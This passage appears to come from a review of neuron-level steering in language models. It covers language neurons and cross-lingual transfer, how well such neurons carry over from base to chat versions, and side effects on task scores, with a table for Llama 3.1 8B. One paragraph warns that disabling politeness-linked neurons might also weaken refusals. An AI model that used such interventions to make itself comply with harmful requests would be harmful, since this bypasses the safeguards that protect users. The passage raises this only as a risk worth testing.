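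Controlling a model's language neurons does not necessarily make it better at tasks in that language. In *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral Nemo on tasks in English and tested them in other languages. During the test, they tried to improve the models' performance by setting the neurons for the target language to values typical of that language.

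In the first task, the model had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Llama's largest gain was in Urdu, where accuracy rose from 70.0% to 70.4%. For Mistral Nemo, one setting cut accuracy in Vietnamese from 80.5% to 40.7%. Further training of only the language neurons didn't help either, and gave about the same results as training random neurons.

These neurons can thus affect which language a model writes in without improving how well it works in that language. Style neurons might have a similar limit, where a "legal" neuron adds legal vocabulary without making the model better at drafting a contract. *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages* (2025) instead uses neurons that languages share to choose a "bridge" language between them. This suggests that the shared neurons that Lai and colleagues discard may still be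 useful for style.

### Do the neurons survive fine-tuning?

Developers usually turn a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model by training it further. If this training changes which neurons control style, a published list of style neurons would apply only to the model version in which researchers found them.

The evidence is mixed. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 3B and found that only 8% to 29% of the 200 neurons selected for a task were the same in both versions, even for naming capitals and matching verbs to subjects. This overlap is small but well above chance, since two random sets of 200 would share almost none.

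*Flash Interpretability* (2025) found more stability. It links each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B to the token that best matches its weights, and 75.4% of neurons kept the same top token in the chat version. One was a neuron for "dog". When the researchers fixed that neuron's value at 145 in the chat model and asked the model about its favourite animal, it always answered with dogs.

These two results can both be true if fine-tuning leaves most neurons' word associations intact but changes how strongly each neuron fires on a given prompt, which is what selection rules measure. A small change in activation can push a neuron off a list of 200 taken from more than 100,000.

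Control depends more on whether the old neurons still have an effect. *CRANE* (2026) selected language neurons in the base version of Llama 2 7B and reused them in the chat version without a new search. The intervention still harmed performance in the target language, most clearly for Vietnamese. Neurons chosen only for their activations had small and inconsistent effects on language-understanding tasks. This suggests choosing neurons by their influence on the output could also make style control more durable.

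*H-Neurons* (2025) found that neurons linked to hallucination in chat models also tended to distinguish false answers from true ones in the corresponding base models. However, the typical size of their activations had changed, so a threshold learned on one version was unreliable on the other. Style methods that add a fixed amount to a neuron's activation could face the same problem, because an amount that works in the base model might be too small or too large after fine-tuning.

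Connections between components show a similar pattern. In the study of anchoring, sets of connections found in a base model worked much better than random ones in its chat version, and vice versa, but the smallest sets didn't always transfer cleanly. This matters because the main appeal of neuron control is that it needs only a small set. Researchers could test whether style control transfers by selecting formality neurons in a base model, using the same ones in the chat version, and comparing the results with those from newly selected and random neurons.

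### Effects on other abilities

Lai's and Kong's groups measured only style transfer, not how altering the neurons affects knowledge, reasoning, instruction-following or refusals. Studies of free writing report some side effects. Two groups reached very different estimates of how much NPTI, the personality method, harms performance on school maths. Switching off toxicity-detecting neurons lowered Llama 2's score on general-knowledge questions by about 17 points.

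In Mondal and colleagues' second task, the models answered questions about a passage, and an answer counted only if it matched the correct one exactly. The researchers replaced the activations of the target language's neurons with the mean, the 90th percentile, zero or the 10th percentile. They chose the neurons either by the entropy rule or by a new rule based on how often a neuron exceeds a high activation. The table gives the percentage of exact matches for Llama 3.1 8B.

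| Rule and language | Unchanged | Mean | 90th percentile | Zero | 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, Vietnamese | 41 | 40 | 31 | 32 | 10 |
| Entropy, Hindi | 38 | 40 | 36 | 23 | 37 |
| Entropy, Chinese | 56 | 10 | 3 | 33 | 33 |
| High activation, Vietnamese | 41 | 39 | 23 | 42 | 36 |
| High activation, Hindi | 38 | 34 | 36 | 38 | 31 |
| High activation, Chinese | 56 | 61 | 56 | 55 | 50 |

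Setting "Chinese" neurons to their mean on Chinese text cut exact matches from 56% to 10% when one rule selected the neurons, but raised them to 61% when the other did. The two rules picked largely different neurons, so the side effects could not be predicted from the label "Chinese neuron". The new rule is also hard to reproduce. As printed, it measures how often a neuron exceeds its own 90th percentile, which is 10% of the time for every neuron, so it cannot distinguish between them. The researchers may have used a threshold based on many neurons instead.

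The damage was smaller than the fall from 56% to 3% suggests. A second score, which gives credit for partial word matches, fell only from 77.5 to 56.1. The model therefore still found much of the right information but often failed to give the exact answer. This would be a serious problem for a program that needs an exact answer, though a person reading the reply might hardly notice.

Mondal and colleagues conclude that setting neurons to zero doesn't greatly reduce task performance, but with the entropy rule it lowered Llama's scores on questions about a passage by 9 to 23 points and Mistral Nemo's by 16 to 33. Their conclusion holds for the sentence-judgement task and nearly holds for the high-activation rule. Testing only the sentence-judgement task would have missed the large drops, and multiple-choice tests can likewise miss the incoherence that strong activation steering causes.

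The researchers suggest that the neurons are polysemantic, so overwriting them also removes information that the task needs. Consistent with this explanation, *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* reports that the neurons that move a model's internal representation between languages are essential for reasoning, and that many of these neurons are not specific to one language. Style interventions run the same risk because some of the units they change also carry content or support many kinds of writing.

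Side effects matter less if the intervention is active only while the model rewrites one sentence than if it stays on throughout a conversation, where the user may ask for a joke and then for help with a tax form. A useful test would compare the model's answers to the same mix of questions with the intervention on, with it off, and with it applied to randomly chosen neurons instead.

Refusals deserve particular attention because, if some neurons support both politeness and refusals, switching them off to make a model blunter could also make it more willing to help with harmful requests. Unwanted changes in style would be easier to check because Lai and colleagues already have a classifier for each of their six style pairs. They could run all six on every output and see, for example, whether more formal text also becomes more polite.

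### Small models with open weights

All these methods need access to a model's internal activations, which usually means having its weights. Someone who uses a model only through a website or a programming interface can't switch its neurons off unless the developer provides a way to do so. Developers of closed systems could run the experiments, but outside researchers couldn't check the results.

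Most of the experiments used open models with 10 billion parameters or fewer. The toxicity study tested models of up to 40 billion, and the largest test of style transfer used a 70-billion-parameter model. The method showed no sign of weakening with size in that test, but the two Llama 3 models belong to the same family and probably had similar training data. The result provides little direct evidence about the largest systems of 2026.

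Some large models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of the many feed-forward blocks in a layer. A neuron in one of those blocks can affect a token only if the model sends the token there. Controlling a style might therefore require separate neurons in many blocks, and a short list of neurons found on one kind of text could miss the blocks that the model uses for another.
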